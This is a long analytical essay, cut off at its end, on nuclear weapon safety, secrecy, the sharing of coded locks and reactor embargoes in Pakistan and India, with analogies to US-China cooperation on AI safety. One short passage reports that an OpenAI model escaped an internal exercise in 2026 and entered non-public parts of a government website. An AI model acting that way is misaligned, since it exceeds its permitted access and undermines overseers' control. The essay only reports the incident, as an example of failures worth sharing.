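Jordan Seng argued in the 1990s that small nuclear states have advantages in command and control. A country with twenty warheads needs fewer guards, sites and commanders than one with twenty thousand, and can check each of them more carefully. A few weapons are also easy to move and hide, so a government that is confident they are well hidden doesn't need crews ready to launch within minutes.

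A government can also store its weapons in pieces. A warhead whose nuclear core is in another building can't produce a nuclear explosion, even if its explosive burns or detonates. Separate storage therefore makes up for many design flaws, including the kind that worried the inspectors in Iraq. Governments can also fit simple mechanical devices that delay unauthorised use, or require several people to be present. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* notes that such measures are available to states without advanced coded locks, and that even those locks only delay an unauthorised user.

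Suppose a country has 50 warheads and assembles them for ten days in an average year. That is 500 warhead-days, compared with 18,250 if they were always assembled. The danger per assembled day would have to be about 36 times as high for the total risk to be the same. In a crisis it might well be much higher, because crews would be assembling weapons in a hurry, with little practice and perhaps under attack.

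Feaver takes this last problem seriously, and Knopf places him with the pessimists. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), Giles Arceneaux and Feaver sort command systems by when leaders hand over the ability to launch:

- Under *delegative control*, officers have usable weapons even in peacetime. This is the least safe arrangement, because it relies almost entirely on their discipline.
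- Under *conditional control*, leaders keep the parts separate in peacetime but assemble and hand over weapons early in a crisis. The enemy may take this for preparation to attack, and the military gains influence just as information becomes less reliable.
- Under *assertive control*, leaders wait until late in a crisis. This protects very well against accidents and unauthorised use, but an enemy who strikes first may destroy the leadership before it can respond.

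Sagan's position here is closer to Seng's than the debate suggests. Sagan thought that safety problems would stay largely dormant until new nuclear states deployed fully assembled weapons. He also thought that the United States and Russia should copy the small, dismantled arsenals of some newer states. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) argues that insecurity comes from how states deploy their weapons rather than from proliferation itself.

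A government that denies having nuclear weapons can't easily put them on aircraft or parade them on missiles, so it has a reason to leave them in storage. Secrecy may therefore lead to warheads being kept more safely, even though it may also make the warheads themselves worse.

### Pakistan as a test

Pakistan developed its nuclear weapons in secret and tested them openly in May 1998, two weeks after India's tests. It set up its National Command Authority, which controls the weapons, in 2000. This fits Sagan's second reason, since formal oversight came only after the secrecy ended.

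Pakistan doesn't publish its storage arrangements, but outside analysts generally believe that it keeps warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, and perhaps the nuclear cores apart from the rest of each warhead. If so, this supports Seng's view, and it would also partly make up for the coded locks that the United States refused to supply. But outside estimates now put the arsenal at about 170 warheads, so it's no longer very small. Pakistan has also developed short-range missiles for use against an invading army. Commanders would have to move these towards the border early in a war, which is the pattern that Arceneaux and Feaver call conditional control.

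Several crises have strained this system. India and Pakistan reportedly raised the alert level of their nuclear forces during the Kargil conflict of 1999 and again after an attack on India's parliament in December 2001. In 2019, India became the first nuclear power to bomb the undisputed territory of another. Militants have also attacked nuclear-related sites in Pakistan. None of these events is known to have caused a nuclear accident, which supports Waltz's view, but they are the situations Sagan warned about.

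The prime minister has traditionally chaired the National Command Authority, but Tertrais wrote in 2013 that few people doubted the military would have the final say. The military's formal power has grown since. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 led to a single Chief of Defence Forces, Field Marshal Asim Munir, who also heads the army. In July 2026, General Aamer Raza became the first commander of a new National Strategic Command that oversees the nuclear weapons, according to Awani's *Pakistan namakan panglima Markas Strategik Nasional baharu* (2026). The following month, the National Assembly amended the law on the National Command Authority while the opposition walked out, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026).

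One commander with clear responsibility might find and fix faults faster than a committee. But Sagan regards civilian checks on the military as the main protection against the military's biases, and Outlook India's *Pakistan Overhauls Military Command Structure After Five Decades* (2026) describes concerns that the reform weakens civilian oversight. Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, argues that Munir now has more scope to act without consequences and that this endangers Pakistan's neighbours. These risks come from Pakistan's domestic politics, and looser export controls would not have removed them.

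### What a clean record shows

No new nuclear state is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not much, because there are few such states and their records are short. India and Pakistan have each had openly tested weapons for 28 years, and North Korea for 20, which makes 76 country-years in total. If each country has the same chance p of an accidental nuclear explosion every year, then

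chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^76

The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of the three countries has such an accident over the next 20 years.

| Annual chance per country | Chance of a clean record so far | Chance of an accident in the next 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | 6% |
| 1% | 47% | 45% |
| 2% | 22% | 70% |
| 4% | 4% | 91% |

The record makes an annual chance of 4% unlikely, but it isn't enough to distinguish well between 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold difference that matters greatly to anyone living nearby. Knopf also concludes, without the arithmetic, that existing evidence can't settle an argument about a rare event that hasn't happened yet.

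A government would struggle to hide a nuclear explosion, but it could hide a fire, a dropped warhead or a mistaken alert. Many American near-accidents became public only decades later, and North Korea is unlikely to be more open. The absence of explosions is also weak evidence that the designs themselves are safe. If the warheads have spent most of their time disassembled, it mainly shows that storing them this way works.

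### Who or what the secrecy is for

The nonproliferation regime is partly responsible for secrecy's effects on safety if it leads governments to hide their weapons, but governments also have other reasons for secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union developed their first bombs in secret long before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A country close to having a bomb is also a tempting target, because its enemies can still attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had a strong reason to hide its later work, regardless of the treaty.

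Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to hide its weapons programme from inspectors. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed, so building weapons did not violate the treaty, but they still risked sanctions and the loss of American support if they announced them.

Fear of attack probably explains secrecy best before a country has a usable weapon. Once it has several and can threaten retaliation, it no longer needs complete secrecy to avoid attack, and the wish to avoid diplomatic penalties probably explains secrecy better. India and Pakistan seem to fit this pattern. Each could make weapons for years before testing openly in 1998, and other countries responded with sanctions but did not attack. The nonproliferation regime may therefore have prolonged the secrecy by some years, during which neither country could carry out the full tests that would have helped its designers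 make safer warheads.

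## Sharing and withholding nuclear weapon locks

After Pakistan openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States could have offered it safety technology without exposing a secret. The obvious candidate was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock designed to prevent unauthorised use. The United States had told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s, during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, but it refused to share them with Pakistan, a much friendlier country.

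### How a coded lock works

A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the circuit that arms a nuclear weapon. The first ones, which American engineers fitted to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, were fairly simple switches with short numerical codes. If a code has four digits and each attempt takes ten seconds, a thief can try all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. Later locks have longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. If the code has six digits and the lock allows ten attempts, the thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

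A thief might have more success wiring around the switch than guessing the code. Designers therefore moved the lock deeper into the warhead, among the parts that fire the explosive, so that anyone who tried to reach it would probably wreck the weapon. This also made the lock harder to share. An American engineer could suggest putting a coded switch in the arming circuit without revealing anything about a warhead's design. But to help another country build a lock that thieves can't bypass, the engineer would need to know how that country's warheads fire, and might have to reveal how American ones do.

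PALs mainly guard against unauthorized use, and weapons rely on other devices to guard against accidents. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a bomber that broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. In one of them, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Stronglinks and weaklinks are the modern safeguards against such an accidental explosion, and a country with good locks could still lack them.

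### Four decisions about sharing

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why the United States has shared this kind of technology with some rivals and withheld it from others. It compares four cases, using archives and 20 interviews. The table adds each country's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Case | Technology | Earlier contact between weapon engineers | Position under the treaty | Decision |
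| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Very little | No treaty yet | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Some visits and limited projects | Recognised nuclear state | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Not a recognised nuclear state | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Several years of joint work | Recognised nuclear state | Shared |

In the first case, sharing required almost no meetings. In December 1962, the Defense Department's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, where the Soviet government could easily learn of it. The Soviet Union later had its own coded locks, though it's hard to say how much American hints contributed to them.

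Sharing with Russia took far more work. American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and their laboratories began joint projects after the Soviet Union collapsed. A 1994 agreement let them exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. The engineers agreed in advance on what they could discuss, and kept to procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs.

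Chinese scientists reportedly asked about PALs in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration feared that an answer would reveal too much about American warheads. American and Chinese laboratories worked together from 1994 on guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control. That programme collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

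According to Ding, complex safety technology depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that engineers pass on by working together and can't fully write down. They can share it without giving away secrets only if they know each other well enough to tell an innocent question from a probing one. Russian and American engineers had built that trust by the mid-1990s.

According to Weaver, a NATO workshop and a Sandia study in the mid-1990s both supported exchanges on warhead safety among the five recognised nuclear states, including China. They advised against a formal summit and recommended informal contacts instead.

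### The case against helping

The recognised nuclear states promise in Article I of the treaty not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so Pakistan is legally a non-nuclear state even though it has nuclear warheads. On a strict reading, an American engineer who improves a Pakistani warhead is helping Pakistan to make one.

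Supporters of sharing reply that a lock adds nothing to a weapon's yield and that Pakistan already had the weapons. This argument is fairly convincing for a simple lock that Pakistani engineers could fit to an existing warhead. It is less convincing for a lock they would have to design into a new warhead, since advice about firing circuits might also make the warhead more reliable. The specialists of the 1990s listed greater reliability and readiness among the risks of sharing.

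Another worry was that if Pakistan received American help a few years after defying the nonproliferation regime, other would-be nuclear states might expect the same treatment. But governments seek nuclear weapons mainly for security and status, and the prospect of free locks adds little to either motive. Washington could also help quietly. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan protect its weapons. The money paid for staff training, helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and a training centre that was still unfinished.

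This simpler help protected weapons mainly from outsiders, which may be the more important protection as long as Pakistan keeps its warheads disassembled. A coded lock would add the most protection in a crisis, when officers near the border might have complete weapons and poor communications with the capital.

### Locks and readiness

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American officials also worried about risk compensation. They feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk.

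An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a country assembles its warheads for ten days a year, and each of those days adds one unit of risk from unauthorised use and one from accidents. A lock cuts the risk from unauthorised use by nine tenths but doesn't change the risk from accidents.

| Help received | Days assembled | Risk of unauthorised use | Risk of accident | Total |
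| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Lock | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Lock, higher readiness | 30 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Lock and equally good accident protection, higher readiness | 30 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The country is worse off with the lock alone if it keeps its warheads assembled for more than about 18 days, but adding stronglinks and weaklinks raises that threshold to 100 days. If risk compensation is the main worry, a donor should therefore be more reluctant to share locks alone than to share them with stronglinks and weaklinks. But the fuller package also reveals the most about warhead design.

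Whether governments behave this way is uncertain. Until the late 1950s, the United States kept the nuclear material in its bombs separate until shortly before use. It then switched to warheads with the material permanently inside, partly so they would be ready faster. Weaver notes that accidents became more worrying after this change. The first PALs arrived several years later and modern electrical isolation only in 1977, so the lack of good safety devices did not stop the United States from keeping its weapons assembled. Pakistan might also raise the readiness of its weapons without foreign locks if it feared India enough.

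American experience in Europe offers more support for the worry. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 were alarmed by how little prevented allied crews from using American bombs. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in 1962, and the American arsenal in Europe grew to about 7,000 weapons by the early 1970s. Without the locks, Congress might have insisted on withdrawing some of the weapons, though Cold War pressure to keep them there was strong.

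### Trust, law and the recipient's gain

Article I can't explain why the United States refused China, because its ban on assistance is meant to stop weapons spreading to non-nuclear states, and China is a recognised nuclear state. American secrecy law limited what engineers could tell foreigners, but the American and Russian governments found a way to work within it. Ding's explanation fits both cases better than the legal one does.

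Pakistan is a less useful test because law and mistrust were both reasons not to share PALs. According to the newspaper, the Bush administration decided that legal restrictions prevented it from sharing them. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The $100 million in simpler help doesn't show which reason mattered more, because helicopters require little trust between warhead engineers and also raise fewer questions under Article I.

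American officials may have shared safety technology only when it couldn't help the recipient catch up, which would explain all four cases about as well as Ding's account does. The Soviet Union already had thermonuclear weapons in 1961, and Russia in 1994 had an arsenal comparable to the American one, so neither had much capability to gain from discussing locks. China, by contrast, was still modernising a much smaller force in the 1990s, and Pakistan had only just tested nuclear weapons.

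France is a partial counterexample. In 1989, the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that American officials had secretly advised the French weapons programme since the 1970s, including on safety. The French described what they were doing, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, a method known as negative guidance. France lagged well behind the United States and had plenty to gain. It was also an ally, and the help suited Nixon's foreign policy. That suggests a president who wants to share technology can find a way around the legal obstacles.

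The contact that Ding emphasises also depends on politics, because engineers from rival weapons laboratories can't work together for years unless both governments let them. Ding's account is probably right about what sharing complex technology requires, but it explains less fully why some countries got the chance to work together and others didn't.

### How much of the mistrust came from earlier denial

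The United States had spent two decades trying to stop Pakistan's programme. In 1990 it cut off military aid, withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for, and suspended the training that had brought Pakistani officers to American colleges. More sanctions followed the 1998 tests. Pakistani officials then had some reason to doubt that American equipment would keep working when they needed it, and few of them had American colleagues to ask. Earlier restrictions were probably a large part of the problem. Still, a government that feared an American attempt to seize its weapons would have been wary of foreign parts in them even without the F-16 dispute.

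China had already lost one nuclear partner in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union withdrew its help. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, argues that the split put the Chinese programme on a more successful path than it would have followed with Soviet aid. That comparison can't be tested, but China exploded a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Losing Soviet help plainly didn't stop the programme, and it strengthened China's commitment to self-reliance.

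Los Alamos hosted a Chinese delegation in July 1978, before the United States and China had full diplomatic relations. Harold Agnew, who directed the laboratory in 1978, first visited China in 1980 and later became the first Westerner to see the Lop Nur nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels, professed an interest in geology and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. Knowing the rock at a test site helps seismologists estimate the size of explosions from far away. The visit built goodwill, but it was also used to gather intelligence, and such intelligence gathering is one reason that contact between weapon scientists doesn't always produce trust.

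The accusations of spying did more than any export ban to end the laboratory programme in 1999. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, thinks Americans underestimate both China's own inventiveness and what cooperation achieved, including better protection of Chinese nuclear materials. He took part in that cooperation, but the improvements are at least consistent with his view. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes further technical projects that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, which NTI blames on strategic competition. NTI helped host an unofficial meeting of experts near Beijing in July 2026.

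The Soviet Union is the best evidence that denying a country technology doesn't have to prevent later cooperation with it. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet Union for four decades, yet its weapon scientists were working closely with American ones within a few years of the Cold War's end. A change in political relations, followed by joint work, overcame the earlier mistrust.

### AI safety methods as something to share

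RAND takes seriously the argument that the United States could share methods for making AI safer with rivals, as it did with early PALs, because an accident with a rival's system could hurt Americans too. It adds that earlier engagement made later nuclear cooperation easier, so contact with Chinese AI specialists now may be worthwhile even if it achieves little at first.

Its main reservation is that safety methods can make AI more capable. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it more helpful and less harmful, or more faithful to Communist Party ideology. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train models to do so. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be particularly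 useful to Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips.

This worry is stronger for AI than it was for PALs. A model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product and military tool, whereas a lock doesn't increase a warhead's yield. RAND compares the methods to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. An army might trust a somewhat safer model with decisions it would never have given to an obviously erratic one, and a remaining fault could then start a crisis. As with the warheads, the added risk from wider use could outweigh the safety gained in each use.

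Withholding the methods has limited value if Chinese researchers will soon discover them anyway. RAND accepts that they probably will, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes very fast. That is a reasonable argument for keeping unpublished training methods secret, but it doesn't apply to human feedback training, which researchers described publicly years ago and Chinese companies already use.

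RAND therefore prefers to start with subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Chinese rules already require some reporting of AI incidents, so American officials might learn something too. Reports of failures seem especially suitable for sharing. During an internal exercise in June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. A short account of how the model got out of the exercise could help a Chinese laboratory prevent a similar failure without showing it how to train a stronger model. A detailed account, however, might also reveal weaknesses that attackers could use.

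### US–China exchange in 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent mostly technical experts and China mostly political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. If Ding is right about trust between engineers, talks between such different teams were a poor way to build it. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

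Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue.

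Neither government has promised to share safety methods. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read these remarks too, which gives them a reason to say less. Some Chinese experts nevertheless want technical contact. One quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic but favours exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises.

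The next round of talks was due in November. As of 17 November, the governments hadn't announced a date, and their public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or which incidents would require a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested that cooperation might begin with nonsensitive technical information. The United States began similarly with the Soviet Union in 1962, when it shared the idea of a nuclear weapon lock but not the designs.

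## Civilian reactors cut off from foreign suppliers

The effects of withholding parts and advice are easier to see in power reactors than in nuclear weapons, because reactor operators report output, radiation doses and breakdowns. Several reactors lost their foreign suppliers after May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor. Canada and the United States began requiring customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India and Pakistan refused, and both kept running the foreign-built reactors they already had.

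### The Karachi reactor after 1976

The Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP), a 137-megawatt reactor on Pakistan's coast, entered service in 1972. Its Canadian CANDU design runs on natural uranium and uses costly heavy water as coolant and to slow the neutrons. According to *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* (Mian, 2000), Pakistan imported essentially all the manufactured equipment, and the builder, Canadian General Electric, never made another power reactor. Spare parts would probably have become scarce eventually even with Canada's goodwill.

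On 23 December 1976, Canada stopped supplying the Karachi nuclear power plant with fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information, according to FAS's *Karachi / KANUPP*. In *Karachi Nuclear Power Plant*, Hussain, a member of the plant's staff, describes how the operators coped. The reactor stood idle for most of 1979 for lack of fuel and parts. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission learned to make the fuel itself, and the plant ran on it from September 1980. Engineers set up workshops and training centres, made their own heat exchanger tubes and spent 15 person-years rewriting the software that controlled the reactor.

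The cut-off also weakened international inspection for a time. Once Pakistan could make its own fuel, the IAEA found it harder to account for everything that went through the reactor. Mian reports that in late 1981 the agency told its board it could no longer certify that nobody had diverted spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Extra surveillance equipment solved the problem by early 1983.

The table shows averages of yearly figures that Mian reproduces. Energy availability is the share of the plant's maximum output that it was able to produce. Doses are in millisieverts, and a typical limit for nuclear workers was 50 a year.

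| Period | Outside support | Energy availability | Yearly dose per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–1976 | Full Canadian support | 43% | 5.7 |
| 1977–1980 | None, and little fuel | 15% | 4.3 |
| 1981–1989 | Almost none, but home-made fuel | 20% | 4.2 |
| 1990–1997 | Limited safety help | 38% | 3.5 (1990 only) |

The plant's output fell soon after the cut-off and recovered once foreign contact resumed. Hussain attributes its frequent outages, which averaged 12 a year, mainly to the loss of the supplier's support. The timing supports this explanation, although Mian suspects poor management and an operator has an obvious motive to blame outsiders.

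A reactor that is idle for lack of fuel is fairly safe, so low output doesn't necessarily mean poor safety. Workers' average radiation doses didn't rise after 1976, though this may be partly because the plant ran less. Leaks of heavy water, a major source of exposure, had begun while Canada was still helping. In the reactor's first five years, 64 workers took in at least twice the permitted amount of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

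### Faults at Karachi and the return of Canadian help

The clearest link between isolation and safety involves the six dump valves that open to shut the reactor down. Hussain writes that the plant had neither spare seals nor drawings for them. Daily tests heavily strained the valves, but engineers had opened one up for inspection only once in about 23 years.

Other faults came from age or design, but isolation made some of them harder to diagnose. In 1989 the operators found that one of the reactor's fuel channels had sagged by 49 millimetres. Pakistan's regulator limited the plant to about 60% of its capacity until 1993, when Canadian specialists helped remove the channel and traced the fault to a leaking joint. Canadian plants had already solved similar problems.

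The plant also spilled 40 tons of heavy water in early 1989, almost a third of its total. Hussain writes that radioactive releases always stayed below 3% of the official limit, but a chart in the same paper appears to show a peak of about 17.6% that year.

IAEA teams reviewed the plant's operation in 1985 and 1989 and, according to Hussain, found that it met the agency's standards. But in 1992 Canada's nuclear regulator, working from limited information that included a new IAEA report, called continued operation "imprudent".

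By then Canadian help had resumed. KANUPP joined two international associations of reactor operators in 1989, and in May 1990 Canada agreed to assist with safety, but only through the IAEA and only with work the agency had recommended. This safety exemption covered inspections, diagnosis and expert visits, but not new parts for the ageing fuelling machine, which helps contain the reactor's hot, pressurised coolant during refuelling.

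Canada had some reason for caution. Mian notes that Pakistan was then building a reactor at Khushab to produce plutonium. Like KANUPP, that reactor reportedly used natural uranium and heavy water, so engineers might have copied or diverted technology meant for KANUPP.

KANUPP stayed open despite the embargo and the Canadian regulator's warning. According to Pakistan's atomic energy commission (PAEC), it shut down permanently on 1 August 2021, about twenty years after the end of its 30-year design life.

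### Parts for Tarapur

India's Tarapur station, near Mumbai, has two American-designed boiling-water reactors that entered service in 1969. The United States supplied their fuel until 1980, and France supplied it from 1983 to 1993. Getting spare parts became a problem after 1978, when a new American law set stricter conditions for nuclear exports.

In 1979 General Electric asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to send six detectors to India's Tarapur plant, where operators used them to calibrate the instruments that measure power inside a reactor. Each reactor needed two. One detector had failed, two more were wearing out, and the plant had a single spare. Shea (1979), in *Component Exports to India for the Tarapur Reactor*, told the commissioners that the detectors were "essential to the safe operation" of the plant. An American reactor that couldn't do this calibration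 would have had to shut down unless the NRC made an exception. But Shea also explained that the law's export criteria didn't allow the NRC to consider safety, however important it was.

By May 1980 the pending export applications covered 150 fuel channels, the metal boxes that surround bundles of fuel. The channels bow with use and can pinch the control rods. In *Safety Significance of Pending Component Exports to India*, Shea (1980) warned that this could eventually keep the reactors from shutting down safely in an emergency. The German firm that had made the last batch had largely left the business.

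The NRC concluded that the applications didn't meet the legal criteria and referred them to the president. President Carter authorised the exports because he thought withholding them would set back nonproliferation, and said his decision set no precedent. In July 1983 the United States promised to supply safety-related parts if India couldn't get them elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

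A law without a safety exemption delayed parts that the government's own experts considered necessary for safety. The delay isn't known to have caused an accident, but Tarapur depended on a president's willingness to override the regulator.

Tarapur's high radiation doses are harder to blame on the embargo. *Safety Review of Operating Nuclear Facilities*, a history by India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, reports that the combined dose of Tarapur's workers reached 5,000 man-rem a year in the late 1970s, five times the level that the regulator later recommended. It attributes the doses to poor fuel and leaking tubes in the steam generators. An NRC record of a visit in December 1972 mentions leaking fuel, so that problem began while Tarapur still had full American support. Doses at India's older plants fell below the recommended level in the early 1990s, while the embargo was still in force,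 after engineers improved the fuel and cleaned radioactive deposits out of the pipes.

India also had limited access to safety information. It began to receive detailed reports of incidents at foreign reactors only in 1984, when it joined the IAEA's reporting system. Indian officials could still learn from well-publicised accidents, and they set up a review of their plants within three months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Business India (1993) complained that the embargo had made India miss six generations of newer boiling-water reactors.

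### The Narora fire

Early on 31 March 1993, two blades broke off a turbine at Narora, the first station India had designed itself. The imbalance wrecked the turbine, and leaking hydrogen and oil caught fire. The flames spread along electrical cables, and smoke drove the operators from the control room. The grid, the diesel generators and the batteries could still supply electricity, but the burnt cables couldn't carry it, so the unit had no power for 17 hours. The operators had shut the reactor down within a minute, and they cooled it by pumping water from the fire system into the steam generators. No radioactive material escaped.

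The operator and the regulator each held an inquiry, and both concluded that metal fatigue had broken the blades, according to the Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Plant Safety and Spent Fuel Management* (1994), a report to India's parliament. According to AERB's history, the operator also hadn't fully followed earlier advice on where to run the cables, and the regulator had no systematic inspection programme before the fire. The published findings don't list isolation among the causes.

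An Indian company had built the turbine to a British design, and the British firm GEC had seen fine cracks in the roots of such blades at other power companies before the fire, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Dealing with turbine blade failures in India*. GEC was still working with India's nuclear plants, and had supplied a new rotor for the Rajasthan station after a blade failure there in 1989, so the embargo may not have kept this warning from India. If it did, it would share some of the blame for the fire.

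Narora's engineers had warnings of their own. Metal rods connect a turbine's blades and keep them from vibrating dangerously at operating speed. An inspection in 1991 found one rod missing from the turbine that later failed, and in December 1992 engineers found 30 missing or broken in the station's other turbine.

### The suppliers' safety exception

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting countries, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1992 it made supply conditional on inspection of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, with exemptions for the recognised nuclear states. Unlike the American law of 1978, its guidelines contain a safety exception. A supplier may waive the condition only in exceptional cases, when it deems a transfer essential for the safe operation of existing facilities and those facilities are under safeguards. It should inform the other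 members and, if appropriate, consult them, but it decides for itself what safety requires, and they can't veto the sale.

Russia agreed in August 2000 to supply uranium fuel to India's Tarapur plant and claimed the transfer was essential for safety, the Arms Control Association reported. The fuel arrived in February 2001. Reeker (2001), in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments and said most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had already expressed strong concerns. Russia used the safety exception again in 2006. The Embassy of India argued that a fuel shortage would have affected the plant's "continued operations under reliable and safe conditions".

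The objection to counting fuel as a safety item is that a reactor without fresh fuel can shut down, after which it still needs cooling, electricity and maintenance, but not more uranium. Every working reactor needs fuel, so an exception that covered it would permit much of the trade that the rule was meant to stop.

India's best reply is that it wouldn't have closed Tarapur. The parliamentary report describes a plan to stretch the station's uranium with plutonium recovered from its spent fuel. Russian uranium might have been safer than a fuel mixture new to these reactors, and it reduced the need to separate plutonium. This is a reasonable argument for selling the fuel, but it depends on India's determination to keep running the plant, and a government could make almost any supply "essential" by refusing to close a plant.

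Canada and Russia made nearly opposite choices about what to supply. Canada refused parts for a machine that helped contain KANUPP's coolant, while Russia supplied fuel that Tarapur needed mainly to keep producing electricity. Canada's arrangement had one advantage in that the IAEA, rather than the seller, recommended the work. A similar independent check and a broader list of parts would probably have served both reactors better.

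The dispute over Tarapur faded as American policy changed. In a 2005 agreement with India, the United States dropped its objection to fuelling the station, according to the Arms Control Association, although in March 2006 it still wanted Russia to wait before supplying fuel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from the inspection rule in 2008.

### Reactors with full access to suppliers

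Reactors with full access to suppliers have also had serious problems. In 1983 a pressure tube burst at the Pickering station in Canada, where KANUPP was designed. According to AERB's history, there was no detectable leak before the tube burst, although the design relied on a leak as a warning. India responded with its own inspection programme and later replaced the tubes in its reactors. The last two Indian reactors with the old alloy ran for the equivalent of almost 12 years at full power without a similar failure.

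In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted prompt inspections of plants at risk but let their owners delay, according to Electricity Forum's *Ohio Nuclear Plant Can Reopen, Agency Says*. Since 2000, the agency had also had a photograph showing signs of the corrosion. Access to suppliers didn't prevent the neglect, but it made the repair much easier because the owner could buy a replacement lid. The reactor restarted in 2004.

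### How much the denial explains

The denial probably explains most of KANUPP's lost output and some of its safety problems, especially the valves that engineers couldn't service and the four years it took to deal with the sagging channel. The reactor's age, its unusual design and Pakistan's decision to keep running it explain much of the rest. At Tarapur the denial created a real risk, which the United States mostly removed by approving the parts. The denial had little to do with the fire at Narora.

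India's later record suggests that domestic priorities mattered more there than foreign supplies. In 1995 the regulator listed 135 unresolved safety issues across the country's nuclear installations, out of concern that important recommendations had long gone unheeded. Tarapur's two reactors shared some safety systems, a known weakness that allowed one failure to affect both. Engineers separated these systems and added three larger emergency generators during a shutdown in 2005–2006, more than two years before the NSG lifted its restrictions. Average output at India's nuclear plants rose from 60% of capacity in 1995–96 to 75% in 1998–99, while the embargo was still in place.

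India could manage this because it had several reactors and a large engineering industry. Pakistan had a single power reactor until 2000 and few firms able to make parts for it, so similar restrictions did more harm there. The restrictions didn't stop either country's weapons programme.

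## Chip export controls and the safety of Chinese AI models

American chip controls withhold computing power, much as the nuclear embargoes withheld fuel and spare parts from reactors in Pakistan and India. AI developers need computing power both to make a model more capable and to find and correct its faults. Chinese companies have released many widely used models since the controls began in October 2022, so outsiders can test whether those models are less safe than American ones.

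### What the controls restrict

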